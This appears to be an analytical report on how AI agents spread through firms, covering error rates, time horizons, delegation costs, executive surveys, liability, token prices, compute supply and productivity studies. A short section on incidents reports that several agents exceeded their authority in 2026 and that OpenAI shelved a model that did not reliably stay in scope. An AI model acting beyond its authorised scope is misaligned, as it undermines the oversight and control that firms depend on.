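There are good reasons to expect a slower pace. The respondents run their organisations' agent projects, and Deloitte sells advice on such projects. Leaders have also made optimistic forecasts over shorter periods. Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* reports that in a Deloitte survey from late 2025, a quarter of organisations had moved a significant share of their AI experiments into regular use, and more than half expected to reach that point within several months. Deloitte's 2026 survey asked a different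 question, so it can't show how many did.

Other surveys find that companies start using agents before they reorganise. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Agentic AI Adoption Is Outpacing Corporate Redesign, MIT SMR–BCG Study Finds* reports that 35% of companies in a global survey had begun using agents. Two thirds of the leading adopters expected to rethink how they were organised, which suggests that much of this work had yet to be done.

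### Using agents to reorganise

Agents could shorten the delay by doing part of the reorganising. One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust to prevent a common kind of memory error. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

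The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* compares this to a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier American company. At that salary, the agents would have cost about a third as much as three engineers, and they finished about 33 times faster. Speed matters especially in a rewrite because programmers usually keep adding features to the old version in the meantime, which can stretch a nine-month plan to two years.

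Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used a model the company had not yet released. His figure for human engineers is also only an estimate. But he published details of the process, including the failures. Early on, the agents kept undoing one another's work. The finished version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

Several things made this project unusually suitable for agents. Sumner had written the original program and could recognise a bad translation. He spent three hours planning with Claude and tried the method on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Most importantly, Bun already had a very large set of automated tests that worked with either language, so the agents could check whether the new program behaved like the old one. Gergely lists an expert engineer, very strong tests and a willingness to spend heavily as the conditions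 for repeating the project.

The project also changed almost nothing outside the code. Users could keep using Bun as before, and nobody had to agree on a new division of work. An insurer could use the same method to move its claims software to a modern system, which would reduce the third of Deloitte's obstacles and perhaps help with scattered data. The insurer would first need tests, and agents might build some of them by recording how the old software handled past claims. But it couldn't work out from past claims whether the manager should stop approving small payments, or who is responsible if the agent gets one wrong.

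The time saved on a whole redesign therefore depends on how much of it is software work. Suppose a redesign takes 24 months, half for software and half for decisions, training and legal review. If agents did the software work 33 times faster, the redesign would still take more than 12 months. Faster software work may also help managers decide sooner, because a firm that can rebuild its systems in weeks risks less by choosing the wrong design.

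### New firms instead of reorganised ones

New firms that start with agents can also change an economy by taking business from old ones. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) notes that firms founded on AI begin at the frontier, skipping the stages that established firms go through.

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with others from the same industry and years. The AI startups had 25% fewer employees, with a larger share of engineers and smaller shares of managers and entry-level staff. Investors valued them about as highly. Kim and Koning conclude that these firms create more value per employee, largely because they build AI into what they sell. But a valuation reflects what investors hope for, and many investors were enthusiastic about anything to do with AI. The size gap was also smaller in a broader sample of venture-backed companies,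 at 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

A rough calculation shows how fast new firms built around agents could replace old ones if no old firm ever changed. It assumes that 8% of firms close and are replaced each year, which is close to the usual American rate, and that every new firm is built around agents. Most firms that open or close are small, so the share of jobs that moves from old firms to new ones is much lower, perhaps 2.5% a year. The share of old firms, or of jobs in them, left after t years is (1 − yearly rate)^t.

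| What the new firms replace | Share of the old ones replaced each year | Years to replace half | Years to replace 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 8% | 8 | 28 |
| Jobs | 2.5% | 27 | 91 |
| Jobs, if replacement is four times as fast | 10% | 7 | 22 |

At the usual rate, new firms would have 22% of jobs after ten years. If their workers each produced a third more, as Kim and Koning's figures would imply if valuations measured output, those firms would account for about 28% of output. Both shares are too high in one respect, because many new firms are restaurants or building companies that have little use for agents. Replacing old firms with new ones at the usual rate would therefore take decades, even if every new firm used agents from its first day.

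New firms could replace old ones faster if agents gave the newcomers a large cost advantage. Agents might also make it easier to start a firm. UNC Kenan-Flagler (2026) reports that venture capital investors are backing more companies with smaller amounts. But a new insurer needs a licence, capital to cover its claims and customers who trust it to pay. An old insurer can also copy what works. *From the firm- to the application-level* argues that AI applications firms once had to build become products anyone can buy, and that imitation will probably hurt small firms most. New firms may therefore speed up the spread of agents more by putting pressure on old ones than by replacing them.

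### How to find out

The most useful measurement would be how long firms take to redesign a process around an agent after buying it, compared across firms that bought in successive years. If that time fell sharply as agents improved, it would support the fast view, but if it stayed the same, the main obstacles would probably lie outside the technology.

Much of the data already exists inside companies. OpenAI knows when each customer bought its corporate product, and Chatterji and colleagues have grouped customers by that date. Many firms also have software that logs when each step of a process starts and finishes. These logs could show when a firm removed a step, changed the order or sent fewer cases to a manager.

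Researchers could calculate the share of each year's buyers that redesigned a process within twelve months. They would have to include firms that had not finished, because the recent buyers that have finished are all fast ones. If the share was 10% for firms that bought in 2025 and 40% for similar firms that bought in 2027, agents would be shortening the delay. The firms have to be similar because the earliest buyers tend to be the most willing to change.

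That would show how fast firms reorganise, but not whether they have to. An insurer with many offices could test this by giving some the agent alone, some a redesigned process without the agent, and some both. It would need the redesign-only offices for comparison because a shorter approval queue would help even without AI. Suppose the agent alone cut working hours per claim by 5%, the redesign alone by 10%, and the two together by 40%. Most of the gain would then depend on combining them, which would support the slow view. If the agent alone cut hours by 35%, the insurer could get most of the benefit before reorganising.

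## How far agents are trusted to act on their own

An insurer that redesigns its claims process around an agent still has to decide which payments the agent may make without human approval. The decision depends mainly on how often the agent is wrong and how much its mistakes cost.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to settle a claim and gets each step right 95% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the result, the agent would settle about 36% of claims correctly (0.95^20). To settle 90% correctly, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

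This assumes that the agent never notices its own mistakes. If it catches and repairs half of them, it settles 60% of claims correctly, and if it repairs nine in ten, it settles 90% correctly. Recovery is easier in programming, where faulty code often produces an error message, than in insurance, where an agent that misreads a policy gets no such warning.

The calculation also assumes that failures are random and equally likely on every job. But when METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which of its jobs the agent could do reliably could hand those over at little risk.

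### Time horizons at higher success rates

Few firms would let an agent work alone if it failed half the time, so the 50% time horizon is a poor guide to how much they can delegate. METR also estimates horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

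A March analysis by METR (2026) gives a formula for any success rate p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, which gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
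| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. The extrapolated figures may be too low, since a few odd failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves raises the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

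The best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts the institute was surveying at the time gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the 99% horizon was 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and doubles every four months, it will take about three years to reach an hour.

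### Are agents becoming more dependable?

A group at Princeton that includes Narayanan and Kapoor sees much slower progress. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as general assistants and as customer-service agents for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. Their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more.

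The measure combines how consistent an agent is from run to run, how well it withstands rewording and faults, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. It deliberately leaves out how often the agent is right. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. A firm would much prefer the second agent, so the measure understates how much buyers have gained from better models.

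Rabanser and colleagues are more persuasive on whether agents can tell their good answers from their bad ones. If they could, a firm would need to check only the doubtful answers. Agents have generally got better at this in the customer-service tests, but not noticeably on the general tasks. The newest models also broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The airline results come from only 26 tasks, because the other 24 in the original set contained errors.

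### When it pays to let an agent act alone

As with a household's purchases, handing over a task pays a firm if

labour saved > agent's price + cost of checking + chance of an undetected error × damage

Suppose a programmer who costs $60 an hour needs two hours to write a software test. An agent writes one for $3, but gets one in five wrong. The programmer spends five minutes running each test on code with a known fault, which exposes 95% of the bad tests. She has to rewrite those herself, so the agent saves an average of $97 of labour per test instead of $120. A bad test that slips through costs $500 to sort out later.

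Suppose a clerk who costs $30 an hour takes six minutes to pay a supplier. An agent does it for 20 cents and gets one payment in a hundred wrong. The firm usually recovers most of the money, so a mistake costs a tenth of the invoice on average. A two-minute check catches nine mistakes in ten.

| | Software test, checked | $20,000 payment, unchecked | $20,000 payment, checked | $200 payment, unchecked |
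| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour saved | $97.20 | $3.00 | $2.97 | $3.00 |
| Agent's price | $3.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Checking | $5.00 | none | $1.00 | none |
| Undetected errors | $5.00 | $20.00 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Gain or loss | +$84.20 | −$17.20 | −$0.23 | +$2.60 |

A programmer should use an agent that fails 20% of the time, but a clerk shouldn't let one that fails 1% of the time make large payments, largely because the programmer can check the agent's work more cheaply. Letting an agent make $20,000 payments unchecked would be worthwhile only if it got fewer than about one in 700 wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that agents have advanced especially far on software work that is easy and cheap to verify.

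The table leaves out the clerk's own mistakes. If she also gets one large payment in a thousand wrong, the agent with a check is no worse than she is, and using it gains the firm $1.77 a payment. A firm that has never measured its clerks' errors can't make this comparison, and may demand more accuracy from the agent than from its staff.

### How much freedom programmers give agents

Anthropic has the most detailed records of what users allow. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

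Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks experienced users had stopped approving every step and instead watched for trouble. But people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would also make the remaining users look more trusting.

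The longest turns grew as well. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Because the rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more independence than users gave them. This supports Amodei's side of his dispute with Patel.

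Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where it is harder to approve every step. Claude made these classifications without access to any checks that customers carried out later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about agents in banks or hospitals.

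Agents at OpenAI still needed help with longer jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### What executives allow

Surveys of executives cover more kinds of work. Sostav, a Russian trade publication, reports one by the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). The accounting and consulting firm EY worked with Oxford Economics on another, described in EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). The outsourcing company Genpact and the research firm HFS ran a third, reported in Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations*. The business publisher PYMNTS surveyed large American companies in November 2026 for its *51% of Executives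 Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology*.

| Survey | Who answered | What they allow | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCS | Over 1,300 executives in 25 countries | 10% let agents decide alone across several business functions | Sostav |
| PYMNTS | Large US companies | 20% would let agents complete tasks, with approval or alone; 78% would limit them to reading company directories | PYMNTS |
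| Genpact and HFS | 545 senior executives in 11 industries | 22% are comfortable giving agents broad autonomy | Express Computer |
| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 leaders of large firms and public bodies that use agents | 41% let agents make or approve material decisions; 21% let them initiate financial transactions | EY |

The results differ partly because the survey questions differ. An insurer that lets an agent approve windscreen claims and nothing else might count towards EY's 41% but not the 10% in the TCS survey. EY also surveyed only organisations that already use agents. PYMNTS's 20% includes companies that would still require approval, so fewer than 20% would let an agent finish a job alone.

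Across the surveys, companies use agents much more widely than they let them act independently. In PYMNTS's survey, 89% of companies used agents, while in Genpact's, nearly 80% required a person's final approval for most actions. The percentages deserve some doubt because TCS, EY and Genpact all sell help with introducing AI. Executives expect the limits to loosen. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% thought most of the agents in use would be generally autonomous within four years.

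### Liability, licences and regulation

Liability determines who pays for the damage in the delegation rule. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling in British Columbia that a company remains liable for the information its chatbot gives. Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about a discounted fare. An agent that can also issue refunds exposes its user to larger losses, and the supplier's contract may limit how much the user can recover.

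In the Genpact survey, the biggest barriers to autonomy were regulatory exposure, reputational risk, poor explainability and unclear accountability. EY's respondents were more worried about the agents themselves, with 55% naming reliability or judgment among their top three barriers. These answers are compatible, because unclear accountability matters less if mistakes are rare. But even a very reliable agent will occasionally make mistakes, and a firm needs to know who is responsible for them.

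In medicine, law and finance, the rules often require a particular person to take responsibility for the work. In the United States, a licensed clinician has to authorise a prescription, a lawyer signs court filings and answers for their contents, and the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company certify its accounts. An agent can prepare all of these documents. But if a filing takes a lawyer three hours to draft and one to review, an agent that drafts instantly lets the lawyer produce at most four times as many, because the lawyer still has to review each one.

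Such rules limit how independently agents work more than how many firms use them, which fits health care's above-average rate of AI use.

Firms also have to explain some decisions afterwards. American lenders, for example, must give rejected applicants the main reasons. In a Harris Poll of 800 executives for Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, almost 95% of chief data officers said they couldn't trace their agents' decisions from start to finish for a regulator. Only 11% of respondents thought agents were ready for sensitive areas such as compliance and hiring, according to Dayanand, in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*

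The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, record-keeping and risk management for high-risk systems, including many that firms use for hiring or lending. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review. A bank can therefore introduce a lending agent sooner and more cheaply, but may have to change it when the duties take effect. If these duties are the main obstacle, European firms should adopt agents for hiring and lending faster during the delay.

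### Whether insurance and audits would speed adoption

Regulation and liability might slow adoption less if firms could insure against agents' mistakes. A firm would then pay a known premium instead of risking a rare but ruinous loss.

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a simulated market. A language model decided for each of 300 imaginary firms whether to use AI and whether to insure it. The firms' losses were based on how a real agent performed on office tasks in an isolated workspace. After 300 simulated days, 84% of firms had adopted AI when insurance was available and 75% when it wasn't. On average, 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance available and 4.3 without it.

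The simulation shows how the mechanism could work, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size. Yuan and colleagues ran each version only three times, and a language model may respond to risk differently from a finance director. They also held constant the tendency of insured firms to take less care.

Insurance alone also makes delegation more expensive on average, because premiums have to cover the insurer's costs as well as its claims. In the supplier example, undetected errors on a checked $20,000 payment cost $2 on average. If insuring the payment costs $2.60, the firm's average loss on each payment grows from 23 cents to 83 cents. A small firm might accept that to avoid a loss it couldn't survive, but a large firm that can absorb an occasional bad payment has little reason to.

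Audits could help both kinds of firm by reducing errors. An insurer might refuse cover until a firm can detect an agent's mistakes and reverse them, much as fire insurers have pressed factory owners to install sprinklers. In EY's survey, 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of these organisations, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. EY warns that this is only a correlation. Organisations that had already delegated more may have needed better controls.

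Insurers have trouble pricing coverage for agents' mistakes. They normally rely on records of past losses, but an agent's error rate can change whenever its supplier replaces the model. One faulty update could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a fire in one factory rarely spreads to the insurer's other clients.

### The effect of incidents

Several agents exceeded their authority in 2026, including during tests at leading AI companies, and suppliers slowed some of their work in response. OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions delayed newer models but did not take existing agents off the market. Between the two pauses, OpenAI repeated its longer-term aim of building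 an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Fortune, 2026).

Buyers showed little sign of slowing down. The share of American firms using AI kept rising into the autumn, as did Anthropic's run rate. Neither figure shows whether firms took permissions away from the agents they already had. PYMNTS found companies very cautious in November, but many had been cautious before the incidents. In the poll for Dataiku, from late 2025, 52% of respondents had already delayed AI deployments over concerns about opaque reasoning, staff trust or integration.

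Smaller failures are so common that a single one probably doesn't make most firms stop using agents. In EY's survey, 99% of organisations had a problem or near miss with an agent in the previous year that required someone to step in. This includes wrong actions that controls blocked in time, and EY did not measure how serious the problems were. The survey covered only organisations that use agents, so it left out any that gave them up after an incident.

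## Prices, computing capacity and the incentive to wait

A firm that trusts an agent with more work gets a larger bill. The bills surprised many companies in 2026, because the price of a token had dropped sharply. In March, OpenAI sold its flagship GPT-5.4 for $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. By the end of July its GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored the same on a common index of ability, cost $0.20 and $1.20, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*.

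### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot, partly because the model rereads the record of the job before every step. Suppose a chatbot reads 10,000 tokens of invoices and writes a 1,000-token answer. At GPT-5.4's prices, this costs 4 cents. Now suppose an agent does the whole job in 50 steps, writing 1,000 tokens at each, and every step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The agent reads 2.55 million tokens, or 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), and writes 50,000. Even at Luna's prices, this costs 57 cents, about 14 times as much as the chatbot's answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a discount of about 90% as typical for text the model has just read. That discount would cut the agent's bill to 13 cents, still about three times the cost of the chatbot's answer.

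Buyers also move to stronger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on three standard tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. And people give AI more to do. Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI* reports that Google's AI products handled 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier.

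An agent that runs up a larger bill can still cost less than a person. Redwood Research estimates that the best models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. At that rate, a twelve-hour task that would cost $720 with a programmer paid $60 an hour would cost about $22 in tokens, before counting failed attempts and checking.

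### What a completed task costs

Researchers disagree about how fast the price of AI work is falling, mostly because they measure different things. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found the steepest fall, in their September 2026 report *The Plunging Price of Thought*. They tracked over time the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, counting both the tokens it used and their price. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* ("Neither electricity nor batteries") reports that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly, at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

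A buyer gets those savings only by always switching to the cheapest adequate model, which most firms don't do. Prices also fall fastest for new abilities, by 66% in the first quarter after a model first reaches a given score and by 32% a quarter two years later.

Gundlach and colleagues also counted tokens when they estimated how the cost of running a test changed between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with the same score. Among models that offered the best score for their cost, they found that the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Among all models, the factor was about half to two thirds as large. Of their three tests, the programming test, SWE-bench Verified, is the closest to an agent's work, but its main estimate uses 13 data points and does not rule out a rise in cost.

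*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the price of a token rather than a task. Zhu estimated each model's ability from its test scores, then used 21,024 list prices to calculate how the token price changed at a given level of ability. That price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with estimates ranging from 29% to 59% depending on the method. All of the fall came in 2025, and prices were flat in the first seven months of 2026, though Zhu's index may not reflect Luna's price cut at the end of July.

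Zhu also published a result for completed tasks in August but withdrew it in the November revision. The token counts behind it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they could not show whether models' token use had changed. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options. Zhu's results therefore don't contradict Emberson and Roodman's, since prices could have fallen 13-fold for the keenest buyer and 40% across the market.

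Forecasts of diffusion depend heavily on how fast token prices fall. If tokens were the whole price of using an agent and the spread in firms' gains (s) were 1, a 13-fold yearly fall would take adoption from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 1.7 years, while a 40% yearly fall would take 8.6 years. But none of the three studies gives a price for a long office task, such as reconciling a month's invoices.

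### Token budgets

Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year and then limited each employee's spending, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*. Other companies set limits too. The table draws on Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*. The IBTimes UK article reports on conversations the research firm SemiAnalysis had with more than 50 corporate customers. The table converts daily limits to monthly ones using 21 working days a month.

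| Company | Limit per employee | Per month | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 | Digiday |
| Stripe and Workday | about $2,000 a month | $2,000 | IBTimes UK |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | $1,500 or more | Business Today |
| PMG, an advertising agency | $50 a day | $1,050 | Digiday |
| Salesforce, sales and service staff | $100 to $1,000 a month, by role | $100–1,000 | Business of GTM |
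| Accenture | $29 a month for Claude, then the project pays | $29, no hard limit | Business Today |

Most of these limits leave room for heavy use. An Uber programmer whose time is worth $60 an hour would have to save 25 hours a month, about 15% of working time, to cover the full $1,500 for one tool. PMG gives a larger budget to staff who keep reaching the limit, or advises them on cheaper models. IBTimes UK notes that the median company spends far less on AI than the technology firms in the headlines, so high bills are probably not holding most firms back.

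Some of the spending was waste. Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of token use because staff were inventing tasks to climb it, and some Meta employees reportedly left agents running for hours for the same reason. Budgets can cut this waste without reducing the useful work that agents do, so a firm that uses fewer tokens may still rely on agents just as much.

Limits can also stop people from finding good uses, which was the main objection among the advertising agencies Digiday interviewed. This is more likely to happen in a legal department that hasn't yet learned what an agent can do than among programmers who already know. Instead of setting limits, many companies have made a cheaper model the default and let staff choose a better one when they need it. Microsoft made OpenAI's models the default for its own programmers and cut its spending on Claude by more than a third.

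### How many agents the chips can run

Suppliers may not have enough chips to serve every firm that is willing to pay. Business Today reported that Google restricted Meta's access to Gemini models in 2026 because Google was short of computing capacity.

Memory is often the bottleneck in running AI agents. To write each token, the chips must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, from memory. One reading can serve many users at once, but the chips also keep a separate working record of the text each user's agent has read. They must reread that record for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, the record takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of text and would take 16 times as much for 128,000. Long texts also need more calculation before the model can start writing.

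Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate if they all ran this model. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, as in ordinary chat, they could generate 20 billion output tokens a second. In two scenarios meant to represent agents, the estimate falls to 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens and to 500 million with 128,000.

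These figures allow a rough estimate of how many agents could run at once, under the following assumptions:

- Only the Blackwell chips count, which were about 40% of the world's AI computing power.
- All of them run Kimi K2.6 without a break, and none of them trains new models.
- Each agent writes 35 tokens a second around the clock. This is the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept.

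Dividing by 35 gives about 170 million agents if they read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, and 14 million if they read 128,000. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If the Blackwell figures grew at the same rate during 2026, they would now be about 790 million and 66 million.

The true number could be well outside this range. Counting the other 60% of computing power and the time agents spend waiting for other software would raise the estimate. But training takes up many chips, and the best commercial models may be larger than Kimi K2.6, both of which would lower it.

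Most people also don't need an agent that runs all the time. Epoch AI calculates that in one month of heavy use, Meta's employees each used about 1 million output tokens per working day, about what one agent produces in eight hours. At that rate, the Blackwell chips of late 2025 could have served between 43 million and 520 million people. Even the low estimate exceeds the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, so the supply of chips need not keep programmers from using agents, but it may be too small for every office worker to use them as heavily as Meta's staff did.

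Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated that demand in May was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about 10-fold a year, while capacity for a given model grew 3.4-fold a year. If supply started at 6 billion tokens a second and both trends continued, demand would exceed supply within five months at the high estimate and in a little over three years at the low one. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon.

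A shortage of computing capacity would slow the heaviest users most. If each agent's computing needs stay the same, capacity that grows 3.4-fold a year allows a speed b of about 1.2. That is more than twice the speed at which American firms are adopting AI, but less than a third of the speed at which Codex's user numbers grew in early 2026.

Electricity could become a tighter limit. Epoch AI reports that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips and needs about 1.1 gigawatts. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s. At New Carlisle's rate, they would need about 3 gigawatts, though newer chips usually do more work per watt. Shipments may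 overstate the growth in usable capacity, because chips can't run agents without power.

### Whether to wait for a better agent

If agents will soon be better and cheaper, a firm might do well to wait. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that buyers who expect a technology to keep improving quickly may sensibly put off buying it, so rapid progress can slow its spread. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises the same question about why anyone would adopt an AI service that will be better and cheaper within months.

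Falling token prices are not a good reason to wait, because firms pay for tokens as they use them. A firm that starts today will pay next year's lower price next year, just like a firm that waited. Waiting makes sense only if it lowers a one-time cost, such as connecting the agent to the firm's systems or training staff.

Suppose a firm can pay 90 now to install an agent that saves it 40 a year after running costs, or pay 60 next year to install one that saves 60 a year.

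| Choice | Savings over three years | Cost of installation | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install now and keep the first agent | 40 + 40 + 40 | 90 | 30 |
| Wait a year | 0 + 60 + 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Install now and switch to the better agent free | 40 + 60 + 60 | 90 | 70 |

Waiting is better than installing now if the firm would be stuck with its first agent, but not if it can reuse the installation for the better agent and switching costs less than 10. The prospect of better models therefore delays adoption only where a firm can't cheaply reuse what it has installed.

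Cheaper installation is a separate reason to wait. If installing the agent cost only 40 next year, waiting would bring a net gain of 80, more than even a free switch would. Agents' growing ability to install themselves is one of the arguments for fast diffusion, but it also gives firms with difficult systems a reason to wait.

Much of an installation should carry over to a better model. The wholesaler would still use the link to its bank, the approval rules and the set of past invoices for testing. Microsoft's change of default model suggests that large firms can switch suppliers without starting again, at least for programming. A firm loses more by switching if it has trained a model on its own data, built elaborate workarounds for one model's mistakes or signed a long contract.

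There is little direct evidence on whether firms are waiting. The share of American firms using AI grew faster after May 2026, while models were improving quickly, so any waiting did not stop the rise. But that share includes firms using chatbots, which cost almost nothing to install. A better test would compare subscription agents that firms can use at once with agents that need months of custom work. If firms are waiting for better models, purchases of custom-built agents should drop when a supplier announces a new model and recover after its release, while subscriptions should hardly change.

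## What has shown up in productivity so far

Researchers have measured large productivity gains on some single tasks and smaller ones in the output of finished products. Most firms report no gain at all, and nobody has yet separated the effect of AI from other causes of growth in national statistics. Most of the detailed evidence comes from programming, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record much of what they do.

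### Single tasks

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review in which most studies of generative AI find productivity gains of 15% to 50%. But most of those studies tested chatbots or autocomplete tools that suggest code as a programmer types.

Results for agents conflict. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools. Two other studies of coding agents found gains of 35% to 40%.

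The type of task may explain part of the difference. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites controlled experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. An isolated task comes with everything the AI needs to know. An experienced programmer on a long-running project knows things about the code that nobody has written down, so explaining the job to an agent and correcting its work can take longer than doing the job directly. The trial also took place before the stronger models of late 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's agents.

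Another study compared different weeks of work by the same 16,223 Microsoft engineers and found that they completed roughly 40% more code changes in the weeks when they used AI most. This may overstate AI's effect, since engineers with a lot to finish in a week will also use the tools more.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed a mid-sized software company for more than two years. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

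Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this method, AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Developers gained about 12% as soon as they started, and the rest came as they used the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with developers who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, but both estimates are statistically uncertain. These methods probably understate the gains, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as if it would have happened without AI.

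Better models could also explain why the gain kept growing, since Anthropic released three during the study. The researchers couldn't separate the two causes. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real dates.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The study did not measure whether the additional code was worth having.

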